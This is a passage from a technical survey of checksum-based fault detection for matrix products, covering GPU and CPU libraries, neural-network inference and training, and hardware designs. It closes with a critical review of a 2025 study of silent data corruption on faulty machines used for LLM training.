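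With this constant, the check detected about 99% of the faults that changed a number by more than one part in 10¹². About 30% of all flips changed the number by less than one part in 10¹⁰, so the misses mostly mattered little. A fixed threshold that ignored the norms did far worse, because the test matrices varied in scale by 16 orders of magnitude.

They also tried ‖C‖ in place of ‖A‖·‖B‖, which takes less computation and worked almost as well. It lowers the threshold when terms cancel. In the example above, ‖C‖ is about 70,000, compared with 4.2 million for ‖A‖·‖B‖, so the threshold k·u·‖C‖ is about 17. An enormous error in C also raises the threshold, but by much less than it raises the verification difference, so the check still detects it. An infinite element needs a separate test because it makes both sides of the comparison infinite.

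Some published thresholds have even less theory behind them. Le Fèvre and colleagues use 10·u times the Frobenius norms of A, B and w (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared elements), and say they chose the 10 arbitrarily. For the random matrices, this gives a threshold of about 213, or ten times a typical element of C.

### A-ABFT and its three-sigma rule

Braun and colleagues wanted a threshold that a GPU could calculate from the data without tuning. Their A-ABFT method estimates the standard deviation σ of the rounding error, rather than bounding its largest possible value, and reports a fault when the verification difference exceeds 3σ.

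The estimate starts from the rounding error of one addition, β·2ᴱ, where E is the exponent of the result and β is the error in the mantissa. Braun and colleagues assume that mantissas follow Benford's law, which in binary means that values just above a power of two are more common than values just below the next one. Under this assumption, β has a mean of zero and a variance of at most 2⁻²ᵗ/8, where t is the number of bits of precision. The rounding error of a whole sum is the sum of the errors of its additions, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

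The variance of each error depends on the size of the running total at that point. If y is the largest of the k products in the sum, the total after j terms can't exceed j·y. Adding up the squares of these limits, and including the rounding of the k multiplications, gives

σ ≤ √[(k(k + 1)(k + ½) + 2k)/24] · y · 2⁻ᵗ.

For long sums this is about 0.2·k^1.5·y·2⁻ᵗ. Hardware that multiplies and adds with a single rounding makes the 2k unnecessary. To find y, the GPU looks up the few largest absolute values in each row of A and each column of B (two in the experiments) and computes the largest product they could form.

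One step in the derivation is not a strict bound. Braun and colleagues replace 2ᴱ with the running total, but 2ᴱ can be up to twice as large, so the formula could in principle give a σ that is too small by a factor of two. They also assume that every partial sum reaches j·y, which more than offsets this error because sums with mixed signs grow much more slowly.

This slack also makes a threshold of three standard deviations enough. If σ were the true standard deviation and the errors followed a normal distribution, 0.27% of correct rows would exceed 3σ, which is about 11 false alarms in a product with 4,096 rows.

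For the random float32 matrices, y is about 135 and the threshold about 1.3. An error of 6% in a typical element would be enough to trigger it. The different rules give very different results for the same matrices:

| Threshold | Value in float32 | Relative to a typical element of C |
|---|---|---|
| 2(k + n)·u·‖A‖·‖B‖ | 4,100 | 190 times |
| Simplified error analysis | 4,100 | 190 times |
| k·u·‖A‖·‖B‖ | 1,000 | 50 times |
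| 10·u with Frobenius norms | 213 | 10 times |
| k·u·‖C‖ | 17 | 0.8 times |
| A-ABFT, 3σ | 1.3 | 0.06 times |
| Estimated actual rounding | 0.005 | 0.0002 times |

Braun and colleagues compared their thresholds with the actual rounding error, which they calculated with a high-precision library. These are their averages for random values between −1 and 1 in double precision:

| Matrix size | Actual rounding error | A-ABFT threshold | Simplified error analysis |
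|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.68 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2,048 | 9.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8,192 | 3.62 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.28 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.03 × 10⁻⁷ |

A-ABFT's thresholds are 50 to 160 times lower than those of simplified error analysis. They are still 750 times the actual error at size 512, and 3,500 times at size 8,192. The gap widens because the formula grows as k^1.5, while the measured error only doubles when the size doubles. (Gao and colleagues later found a gap of 160 to 4,200 times, depending on format and size.)

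To test detection, Braun and colleagues flipped bits during the multiplication. Both methods detected every flip in the sign or the exponent. For mantissa flips, A-ABFT detected 86% to 96% of the significant errors, and simplified error analysis detected 63% to 85%. Only errors larger than 3σ for the affected element counted as significant, so these rates leave out the smallest errors. The results also depend on double precision. Its unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller than that of float32, so even a loose threshold is far below most exponent errors.

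A-ABFT's checks slowed down the largest multiplication, at size 8,192 on an NVIDIA K20C GPU, by 13.8%. A checksum scheme with a fixed threshold slowed it down by 10%, so calculating the thresholds accounted for about 4 percentage points of A-ABFT's slowdown. Simplified error analysis slowed it down by 32%, because calculating its norms used only a small part of the GPU. At size 512, A-ABFT was 27% slower than the fixed-threshold scheme.

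### Checking in blocks

Checking smaller pieces of the multiplication also lowers the threshold. A program can split the columns of A and the matching rows of B into blocks, multiply each pair of blocks, and add the results to C one at a time. The checksum relation holds after every block, so the program can check for errors before the whole product is finished. *On-line soft error correction in matrix–matrix multiplication* (2013), by Panruo Wu and colleagues, does this after each block. A fault then spoils only one block's work, and the usual limit of one repairable error applies to each block instead of the whole product. By the time of *FT-BLAS* (2021), researchers had studied fault tolerance for matrix multiplication extensively, in the 2013 paper and elsewhere, but had done little for the other routines in standard linear algebra libraries.

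Smaller blocks also accumulate less rounding error. In the k·u rule, both k and ‖A‖ are proportional to the contraction length, so reducing it by a factor of 16 divides the threshold by 256. For the random float32 matrices, checking blocks with a contraction length of 256 reduces the threshold from about 1,000 to 4.

Smith and colleagues added checks of this kind to BLIS, an open-source linear algebra library for ordinary processors. BLIS already divides the work into blocks that fit in the processor's caches. On the Intel Xeon they tested, each block multiplies a 96-by-256 piece of A by a 256-by-4,096 piece of B. BLIS copies both pieces into contiguous memory before multiplying them, and their version calculates Bw and A(Bw) during the copying because it has to read the data then anyway.

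The method is a two-sided check with random weights w and v, but the program normally computes only the row check, d = Cw − A(Bw). If no element of d exceeds the threshold, the program moves on to the next block. Otherwise, it also computes the column check, vᵀC − (vᵀA)B, to locate the error. An oversized element of d identifies a row of C, and an oversized element of the column check identifies a column. (The paper's text swaps the two.) If several rows and columns contain errors, some of their intersections will hold correct elements, which the program recomputes unnecessarily.

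Skipping the column check carries a small risk. If the processor misreads an element of A during the multiplication, the error in the row check is proportional to a weighted sum of one row of B. Gunnels and colleagues showed that the row check can miss the error if that sum is zero, which happens with some matrices from physics when all the weights are 1. Smith and colleagues considered this unlikely with random weights.

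They repair errors by recomputing. This requires the earlier values of C, because the program adds each block's result to what C already contains, so it saves a copy of that part of C before each update. If the check fails, it restores the affected elements and recomputes them, delaying this work so that several processor cores can share it.

Gunnels and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid unnecessary repairs when the threshold is set low. The program repeats the multiplication and the check, and if the verification difference is exactly the same twice in a row, it attributes the difference to rounding and accepts the result. This works for errors caused by radiation, which rarely repeat exactly, but it is dangerous with defective hardware, which can return the same wrong number every time, as Facebook's faulty core did.

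### Why a 0.17% check costs 10%

Smith and colleagues count the arithmetic for the full two-sided check. It needs six matrix-vector products, with a total of 4(mn + mk + kn) operations, and the norms of A and B take another mk + kn. The multiplication itself takes 2mnk, so the relative cost is

(4mn + 5mk + 5kn) / (2mnk).

For three dimensions of 4,096, this is 0.17%. The measured slowdown was 10–15%.

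Part of the difference comes from checking in blocks. With a block of 96 by 4,096 and a contraction length of 256, the formula gives about 3.4%, because the multiplication is much smaller relative to the data the check reads. Leaving out the column check reduces this to about 2%.

Most of the rest is time spent moving data, as it was for Shi and colleagues on a GPU. Saving a copy of C adds no arithmetic, so it isn't in the formula, but on the Xeon it took about as much time as the checksums did.

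On a second processor, a 60-core Intel Xeon Phi, the checksums and the copying both added relatively little running time. But the modified library was much slower than the original even with both switched off. Smith and colleagues attributed this to inefficiencies in their prototype, such as extra memory allocations and points where the cores had to wait for each other.

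## Checksums adapted to neural networks, 2020 to 2025

In scientific computing, researchers tried to set the detection threshold just above the rounding error, because they wanted results as accurate as the hardware allowed. Neural networks need less accuracy and often give the same answer when a few intermediate numbers are slightly wrong, so some researchers began to set the threshold by how much an error harms the model rather than by rounding error. Khosla describes the choice of tolerance as the point on which the literature divides, and work on neural networks widened that division.

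### Exact checks in integer arithmetic

Engineers often convert a trained network's weights and activations to 8-bit integers (quantisation) to save time and memory. The hardware multiplies these integers and adds up the products in 32-bit integers. As long as nothing overflows, the arithmetic is exact, so any difference between Cw and A(Bw) means a fault.

In *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), Hari, Sullivan and colleagues at NVIDIA applied checksums to convolutional networks, which analyse images by sliding small filters of weights across them. Convolution is linear, so checksums work as they do for matrix products. The main precaution is to give the checksums enough bits to avoid overflow. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit integers can need 16 + 12 = 28 bits, and the total over all the outputs needs more, so they used 64-bit checksums.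 The check also has to come before the nonlinear activation function, which fast GPU libraries merge into the convolution. They estimated a slowdown of 6% to 23% for a merged version.

They also tested the method with real faults by placing GPUs in a particle beam with on-chip error correction switched off. When the check used sums of both the filters and the inputs, it caught every corrupted output. When it used sums of the filters alone, it missed some, and the pattern of errors suggested that the inputs had been corrupted, which this version of the check does not protect against.

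Facebook's *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* reduces the overhead by storing only the remainder of each checksum after division by 127, which fits in 8 bits. The check then misses a fault only if it changes the row sum by a multiple of 127. Flipping one bit of an integer changes it by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 127, so the check detected all 2,800 bit flips injected into the 32-bit products. It detected 95% of the flips injected into the weights and raised no false alarms in 2,800 clean runs. The check must come before the final conversion back to 8 bits, because rounding numbers before adding them can give a different result from rounding their sum.

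The Facebook team also checked an operation that looks up rows of a table and adds them, with floating-point rounding. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the check raised a false alarm in 38 of 400 clean runs. It detected 99.5% of flips in the upper four bits of the table's 8-bit entries, but only 47% in the lower four. Hari and colleagues had the same difficulty with float16. They could not bound the rounding error across different convolution algorithms and inputs, so they proposed estimating its average and rerunning any suspicious layer on another processor.

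### What inference makes cheaper

All these methods protect inference, the use of a trained network, where the weights stay the same. A program can therefore compute the checksum of the weights once and reuse it for every request, as Kosaian and Rashmi explain in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021). In training, the weights change at every step, so their checksums must change too.

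Kosaian and Rashmi also found a way to check the product without extra memory traffic. In many layers, the GPU's arithmetic units are partly idle while they wait for data from memory. The two researchers had each GPU thread check its own small part of the product using numbers it had already loaded. This takes more arithmetic than one checksum for the whole matrix. Choosing the faster method for each layer reduced the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with always using the whole-matrix checksum.

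Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020) showed in *FT-CNN* that the two gradient convolutions used in training obey the same checksum relations as the forward one, but they tested only inference, where their checks and repairs added 4% to 8% to the running time. Their reasons for not testing training were that it usually takes place in a more stable environment and can recover from some errors. The corruption that Meta and Google later reported in their training runs weakens the first reason.

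### A threshold for damage to the model

If every mismatch is a real error, a threshold is useful only for deciding which errors to repair. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ApproxABFT*, used it this way for vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. Their check adds up the whole output matrix and compares the total with the one predicted from the inputs:

matrix-sum deviation = |eᵀCe − (eᵀA)(Be)|.

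Comparing this single number takes little compute, but locating an error requires summing every row and column of C. Xue and colleagues wanted to skip that work when the error was harmless. In one network, DeepViT-S, accuracy stayed close to normal when the deviation was below about 100.

One group of researchers set a separate threshold for each matrix product, because the same deviation can be harmless in one layer and damaging in another. They injected random bit flips, recorded the smallest and largest deviations, and ignored any deviation in the lowest fraction α of that range. Starting with the smallest product, they raised α as far as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy within 1%. They set to zero any wrong values that the checksums could not repair, which stopped large ones from spreading.

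Compared with repairing every detected error, this reduced the number of multiplications used for checking and repair by 82% at low error rates and 26% at high ones. Accuracy also improved by 3% to 73%, but most of that gain came from setting errors to zero, not from the higher threshold. Xue and colleagues calibrated the thresholds separately for each error rate, so an operator would have to know how often the hardware fails before choosing one.

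A total also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. One error of 1,000 and a thousand errors of 1 give the same deviation. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that these cases can affect a language model very differently. They quantised two openly available models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, and injected errors of chosen size and number into the 32-bit sums. Most matrix products tolerated a few very large errors or many tiny ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors ruined the model's accuracy.

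Their detector therefore considers both number and size. If `freq` errors of equal size `mag` add up to the deviation `MSD`, then mag = MSD/freq. In the experiments, the boundary between harmless and harmful errors was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot:

log₂ freq = a·log₂ MSD − b.

Substituting this into the formula for `mag` gives the size below which errors are harmless:

log₂ mag = b − (a − 1)·log₂ MSD.

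The detector computes the difference between the two checksums for each column and adds the differences to get `MSD`. It then counts the columns whose difference exceeds a size limit, and triggers a recomputation if the count exceeds a second limit. Because a is greater than 1, the size limit falls as `MSD` grows.

Xie and colleagues fitted a, b and the limit on the count by injecting errors and measuring the model's performance. They accepted a rise of 0.3 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, or a fall of 0.5% in accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The threshold therefore depends on the model, the task and the matrix product.

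### Why layers before a normalisation are sensitive

The exceptions were the last product in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block, where even a few large errors were too many. Both feed into a normalisation step that rescales each token's features by their spread. In OPT, this step subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ.

One large error changes the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and therefore every normalised feature. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a single error raised μ from 0.04 to 0.09 and σ from 2.83 to 6.30. A correct feature with value 1 would then normalise to 0.14 instead of 0.34. LLaMA's normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, but it still divides by the root mean square, which one large value can dominate.

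Damage elsewhere stays more local. Converting a sum back to 8 bits limits how large a wrong value can become, and softmax turns each row of attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The scheme was meant to save energy. Lowering a chip's voltage saves power but causes arithmetic errors, and repairing all of them would use up the savings. Xie and colleagues simulated an accelerator that normally runs at 0.9 volts. When one of OPT's attention products ran at 0.72 volts, perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with their detector. The detector saved 23% of the energy compared with the best earlier method. For the two sensitive products in OPT, it saved only about 3%.

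These savings depend on frequent errors. Real faults are rare in a data centre, so recomputing a product after each one takes almost no extra compute, and ignoring small errors saves little. An ignored error also matters more in training, where it can enter the weights and remain there, than in inference, where it affects one answer.

### Extreme values in the attention block

*ATTNChecker* brought checksums to LLM training, but only for the attention block and for three kinds of wrong value: infinity (INF), "not a number" (NaN, the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity) and finite values so large that they soon overflow ("near-INF"). Earlier studies had found that training usually recovers from small errors. But an INF or NaN can turn the training loss into NaN, and the run must then go back to a saved checkpoint.

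To measure this, the team injected single faults into the results of attention products in four models: BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. They repeated this for about 5,000 elements of each matrix. For GPT-2, the loss became NaN in these proportions of the tests:

| Matrix with the fault | INF | NaN | Near-INF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, Q | 91.8% | 100% | 38.4% |
| Keys, K | 86.8% | 100% | 37.2% |
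| Values, V | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Scores, QKᵀ | 56.9% | 54.7% | 0.5% |
| Weighted values | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |

A near-infinite value often leaves the loss finite. The table counts such a case as trainable, even if the error has damaged the model.

#### Carrying checksums through the products

The attention block multiplies its input X by three weight matrices to get Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. It computes scores S = QKᵀ, applies softmax to each row, and multiplies the result by V and then by a final weight matrix W_O. Checking each of the six products separately would add a lot of computation, so the system passes checksums from one product to the next.

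It starts with the column sums of X, eᵀX. Multiplying these by W_Q gives eᵀQ, the column sums of Q, and multiplying them by W_K gives eᵀK. The checksums of S follow from

eᵀS = (eᵀQ)Kᵀ and Se = Q(eᵀK)ᵀ.

One set of sums over X provides both row and column checksums for S, and a single check covers three products. Softmax is nonlinear, so these checksums don't carry through it, and the system takes new column sums of the softmax weights. It combines these with row sums of W_V to check V and the weighted values together. It then reuses the column sums of the weighted values to check the multiplication by W_O. A fault in softmax can go undetected because the new sums are computed from its faulty output.

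Delaying the check until S is complete works because a wrong element in Q corrupts only one row of S, and a wrong element in K corrupts only one column. Waiting until after softmax would be too late, because a column of infinities in S puts an infinity in every row, and softmax can then turn the whole matrix into NaN.

#### Locating and repairing the error

If the differences in the plain and weighted sums are both finite, the system locates the error from their ratio as usual. Otherwise it searches the row or column for the largest value, or for a NaN if the difference is NaN.

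For errors above a limit of 10⁵, adding back the difference would lose the correct value, so the system rebuilds the element from the checksum and the other elements.

If Q was wrong, each column of S has at most one error, and the column checksums can repair them all. If K was wrong, the column checksums computed from it are wrong too. The system then uses the row checksums, which depend on eᵀK and are still correct because they came from X. Afterwards it recalculates the column checksums. The method can handle one fault in each of its three checked sections.

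#### Results, and the errors left out

The system detected and corrected every injected fault while fine-tuning the four models on a small dataset of sentence pairs. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, it slowed the attention block by 11% and the whole training step by 7% on average. Checking less often can reduce this overhead. The team calculated that it would stay below 3.6% at error rates based on Meta's Llama 3 figures.

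The paper reports recovery up to 49 times faster than returning to a checkpoint. Loading the checkpoint and repeating the step took more than twice as long as a normal step, while the repair took less than a tenth of a normal step's time. This comparison assumes that the run saves a checkpoint after every step. Large runs save them less often, which reduces the time spent saving but makes each return take longer. The test on 1,024 GPUs was a simulation of training with up to 100 billion parameters, and the overhead stayed nearly constant as the models grew.

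Handling only extreme values avoids most of the threshold problem. The system treats values above 10¹⁰ as near-infinite, and an error that large exceeds any reasonable rounding tolerance. A program could find such values by scanning the output without checksums, so the checksums are mainly useful for repairing them.

Extreme values are only a small part of what a fault can produce. For a bfloat16 number smaller than 2, only one of the 16 possible bit flips, in the highest exponent bit, can produce a value above 10¹⁰, an infinity or a NaN. The fault tests leave out sign changes, values that drop to zero and errors of ordinary size. These errors are the most likely to go unnoticed, since a NaN loss is easy to spot.

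The system also leaves the feed-forward block and the gradient products unprotected. Gradient products need their own checksum identities, such as the one that AEGIS, a 2026 system for production training, uses for attention gradients. The system assumes that faults are brief and random, but those that Lei and colleagues found were repeatable.

### Checks built into the hardware

Software checksums have to read the matrices again, but a matrix unit can add up the numbers as they pass through it. In *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication* (2023), Bal, Mummidi and colleagues designed such a check for units like those behind Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), processor instructions that multiply small blocks of a matrix. Intel had not published its unit's design, so the researchers built two plausible versions. Extra adders sum the columns of the input matrix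 A as they enter and the columns of the output matrix C as they leave.

In simulations with 8-bit integers, the check detected the injected error in all 1,000 test products and raised no false alarms. The added circuits increased area by less than 2%, and power by 1.3% in one design and 7.2% in the other. The paper also reports a 7.7% increase in latency for one design, but this seems to be a misplaced decimal point, because the check adds one cycle to 129, or 0.8%.

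Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, proposed a single check for the whole attention computation, including softmax. They add a column to V containing its row sums. The accelerator applies the softmax weights to this column as to the others, and the result should equal the sum of the output row. In their hardware design, the check increased area by about 5% and power by less than 2%. They reported detecting 97% to 99% of single injected faults.

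The method may protect less than its reported detection rate suggests. The check column and the output use the same softmax weights, so their sums match whatever those weights are. If a fault changes a score before softmax, both sums change equally and the check passes. The reported rate is hard to reconcile with this gap, because many of the accelerator's registers hold the queries used to compute the scores.

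Titopoulos and colleagues chose their tolerance of 10⁻⁶ by experiment, using bfloat16 arithmetic and double-precision checksums. Rounding a single number near 1 to bfloat16 can cause an error thousands of times larger than that tolerance. The false positives they report come from faults injected into the checksum registers, so the results do not show how often rounding alone would exceed the tolerance.

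## A 2025 test on faulty machines, where the checksum found almost nothing

Most of the detection rates above come from faults that researchers injected in software, and a randomly flipped bit may behave differently from a defective chip. Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon Web Services, tested a checksum on 15 machines that produced SDC without injected faults. The checksum raised frequent alarms on only one. They concluded that checksums cannot reliably detect SDC in LLM training and that repeating the computation may be the better defence.

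The checksum test is a small part of the paper, which mostly measures the errors themselves. Those measurements help explain why the checksum found so little.

### Pairing each faulty machine with a healthy one

The machines were nodes (servers holding several accelerators) in a cloud provider's data centres. The provider tests each node after installing it and whenever a customer returns it. The tests stress the links and compute units, and include a short LLM training run with a known correct output. The 15 faulty nodes had failed these tests because of SDC, and another 15 had passed.

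Healthy nodes can produce slightly different results if they add numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues therefore used the XLA compiler, which fixes the order of the instructions. They confirmed that the healthy nodes all gave exactly the same results, so any difference between a faulty node's results and a healthy node's was corruption.

One wrong value affects everything the program later computes from it, so comparing two separate training runs would not show how often the hardware failed. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a faulty node and a healthy node simultaneously. After every attention block and feed-forward block, in the forward and backward passes, they compared the two outputs and then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones, so that each block started from correct inputs. The healthy node did the comparison because the faulty one might have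 made mistakes there too.

This experiment used a 16-layer model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, trained in bfloat16 for 4,500 steps. A second experiment, with 32 layers and 2,500 steps, overwrote only the weights, once per step, to measure the error in a whole step's gradient. A repeat of the second experiment overwrote nothing, so that errors could accumulate.

### What the faulty machines got wrong

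Mismatch frequency is the fraction of a block's output elements that differ from the healthy node's. Mismatch severity is the average relative error of those wrong elements, so a severity of 1 means they were off by 100% on average, as they would be if the hardware had replaced them with zeros. Gradient noise is the L2 norm of the error in the gradient divided by the L2 norm of the correct gradient. The table gives the highest value for each node, which for the first two measures is taken across the four kinds of block computation (attention and feed-forward, each forward and backward).

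| Node | Mismatch frequency | Mismatch severity | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,392 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0 | none | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0 | none | below 0.0001% |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 89 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.5 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 × 10¹² | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,120 | 1.0% |
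| 11 | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 7,680 | 5.1% |
| 12 | 0 | none | 0.2% |
| 13 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 | 3.7% |
| 15 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.02 | 0.04% |

Error rates varied enormously between nodes. Node 11 got 2.9% of its forward attention outputs wrong, while Node 15 got about one element in 10¹⁴ wrong. The errors also came in bursts. Node 7 produced none for most of the run, and Nodes 10 and 11 had their highest error rates in the first few steps, when startup probably put more load on the system.

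Even the highest severities can come from small wrong values, because severity is a relative error. If the correct gradient is 10⁻¹⁵ and the hardware returns 0.01, the relative error is 10¹³. Node 9 had a severity of nearly 10¹³, yet its gradient noise never exceeded 1.7%.

When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the training loss on every faulty node stayed nearly identical to the healthy node's, but the weights drifted apart. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues infer that the corruption only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

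Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available model, on six multiple-choice tasks, and most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. For comparison, they reshuffled the training data on a healthy node, which changed 6.7% of the answers on CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension. Apart from Node 6, no faulty node changed more than 6.2%. They conclude that corruption changes predictions no more than reshuffling does, but in their ScienceQA results five faulty nodes changed 15% to 21% of the answers, while reshuffling changed 14.6%.

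Node 6's models scored zero on two of the six tasks, the reading tests CosmosQA and RACE. On CosmosQA, the training loss spiked near the end of the run, too late for the model to recover. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes on that task, but their models recovered. In the earlier experiments, Node 6 had been one of the milder cases, with fewer than two wrong elements per billion and gradient noise of 0.4%. A machine's measured errors on one workload were therefore a poor predictor of the damage it could do on another.

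### The checksum run

For the checksum test, Ma and colleagues trained an 8-layer model in float32 and checked every linear layer in the forward and backward passes. They used a check vector of ones and the k·u rule, which sets the threshold at k·u·‖A‖·‖B‖.

The checksum raised frequent alarms only on Node 14. It raised few or none on the other nodes, including Nodes 10 and 11, which had made by far the most errors in the bfloat16 comparison. Node 14 had seemed almost healthy in that comparison, with a single burst of errors in its forward attention outputs.

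Ma and colleagues describe the checksum as failing to detect SDC with high precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of corrupted products that raise an alarm. In float32, a healthy node raised no alarms, so precision was not the problem. Measuring recall requires knowing how many products were corrupted, but they report no comparison with a healthy node during the checksum run. A node without alarms may have produced only correct products, or wrong ones that passed the check.

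### Why the rule breaks down in bfloat16

They used float32 because the k·u rule rests on a textbook bound that requires k·u to be at most 0.01. For a contraction length of 4,096, they calculated these values:

| Format | k·u as published | k·u with the unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0005 | 0.00024 |
| float16 | 4 | 2 |
| bfloat16 | 32 | 16 |

The published values are twice as large because Ma and colleagues took u from a PyTorch function that returns machine epsilon, which is twice the unit roundoff. Using the unit roundoff instead doesn't change the conclusion, since float16 and bfloat16 are still hundreds of times over the limit.

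The limit matters because the worst-case factor (1 + u)ᵏ grows exponentially with k·u. In float32, (1 + u)⁴⁰⁹⁶ is 1.00024. In bfloat16 it is about 8.6 million, so under the worst-case analysis a correct machine could return almost any result.

When Ma and colleagues tried the rule in bfloat16 anyway, healthy nodes raised several false alarms, which the team took as confirmation. But the rule as written cannot explain these alarms. With a vector of ones, no element of Cw or A(Bw) can exceed ‖A‖·‖B‖ by more than rounding error, so on a healthy machine the two sides can differ by at most about 2·‖A‖·‖B‖, while the threshold in bfloat16 is 32·‖A‖·‖B‖. A rule this loose should almost never raise an alarm, even on a faulty machine. The false alarms may have come from how the program computed the norms or the sums in bfloat16.

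The value of 32 also assumes that the hardware rounds to bfloat16 after every addition, whereas accelerators generally accumulate in float32. The calculation therefore rules out this formula in bfloat16, but not other formulas.

### Were the errors too small?

Ma and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of alarms in float32. One is that the errors were too small to exceed the threshold. They support it with an estimate for Node 10, where 0.478% of the forward attention outputs were wrong, by a factor of up to 1,120. Multiplying the two gives

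4.78 × 10⁻³ × 1,120 = 5.35,

so they estimate that a row sum of C would change by a factor of about 5. They assume that the verification difference would grow by a similar factor, which is unlikely to push it over the threshold.

This is a mistake, because without a fault the verification difference is about the size of the rounding error, not the row sum. A fault that changes the row sum by five times its value raises the verification difference from almost zero to five times the row sum.

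In the random float32 matrices from the earlier comparison of thresholds, a typical row sum is about 1,365, and rounding produces a verification difference of about 0.005. Changing the row sum by 5.35 times its value would raise the difference to about 7,300, more than a million times the rounding error. The k·u threshold for these matrices is about 1,000, or 2,000 if machine epsilon is used for u, so the check would raise an alarm.

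The estimate also combines an error frequency averaged over all 16 layers, 0.478%, with a figure of 1,120 from the fifth layer alone, where 0.277% of the elements were wrong. Using the fifth layer's frequency gives 3.1 instead of 5.35. The estimate is supposed to be a worst case with every error in one row, but 0.478% of a 4,096-by-4,096 output is about 80,000 elements, enough to fill 19 rows.

None of this proves that the checksum should have caught Node 10. Severity is a relative measure. An element that should have been 0.01 but came out as 11.2 has a relative error of about 1,120, but an absolute error of 11 would easily pass the check in the random example. Deciding whether the checksum should have caught Node 10 would require the absolute sizes of the errors or the verification differences.

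The explanation is more convincing for other nodes. On Nodes 4, 5, 6, 8, 13, 14 and 15, the highest severity was at most 13.5. For the random matrices, an error in a single element has to be 50 to 100 times the element's typical size to exceed the k·u threshold, so the checksum would usually miss errors like these.

Real faults can cause even smaller errors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, one of which returned float32 products that were wrong by less than 0.001.

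However, a checksum with a tighter threshold might still catch errors that are too small for this one. The A-ABFT threshold for the random matrices was about 6% of a typical element. If the errors in float32 had the same relative size as those in bfloat16 and affected typical elements, that threshold could have caught the worst of them on six of the seven nodes, all except Node 15.

### Did the check prevent the faults?

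Another explanation is that the checksum slowed the accelerators down, and less heavily loaded hardware makes fewer errors. Several measurements fit this. When Ma and colleagues compared the outputs of every block, which kept the accelerators waiting, Node 14 rarely made an error in more than 4,000 steps. When they intervened only once per step, the same node's gradients were wrong at every step. Nodes 2 and 12 made no errors in the block comparison but did have gradient noise.

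Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two defective GPUs, where adding code to inspect intermediate results lowered the error rate. Detailed monitoring can therefore hide the fault an engineer is trying to find.

If this happened in the checksum run, the checksum raised no alarms because the products were correct. The experiment would then not show how many corrupted products a checksum misses. The problem would also be specific to slow implementations, since a check that barely affects the load on the hardware would leave the faults in place. Node 14 kept producing errors while the checksum was running, which is evidence against slowdown as a complete explanation.

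### Were the faults outside matrix products?

The third possibility is that the hardware made errors in operations that the checksum did not cover. Ma and colleagues suggest that manufacturers test matrix units so thoroughly that the remaining defects more often affect other hardware. Their measurements cannot confirm this, because they compared outputs at the end of each attention or feed-forward block. A block also contains nonlinear functions such as softmax, so a wrong output could have come from any of its operations.

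Later evidence gives the suggestion some support. Matrix multiplication was the first operation to fail on only 4 of Zheng and colleagues' 23 GPUs, although some of the other operations, such as attention, include matrix products. If most faults occur elsewhere, checksums would miss most faulty machines even with a perfect threshold. This is a more serious objection to checksums than one loose threshold rule.

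### A different precision uses different circuits

Ma and colleagues measured the errors in bfloat16 but tested the checksum in float32. Changing the format can change which circuits do the arithmetic. On NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary float32 products run on general-purpose cores, while bfloat16 products run on tensor cores. Zheng and colleagues repeated matrix products in several formats on the four GPUs where matrix multiplication had failed. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, but three gave wrong results in float32 and three in float64.

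This would explain why Node 14 was rarely wrong in the bfloat16 block comparison but raised frequent alarms in float32. Nodes 10 and 11 could have had the opposite problem, a defect in the low-precision arithmetic circuits, which a float32 run does not use. This is only a plausible reading, because the accelerators in Ma and colleagues' nodes may be built differently from NVIDIA's.

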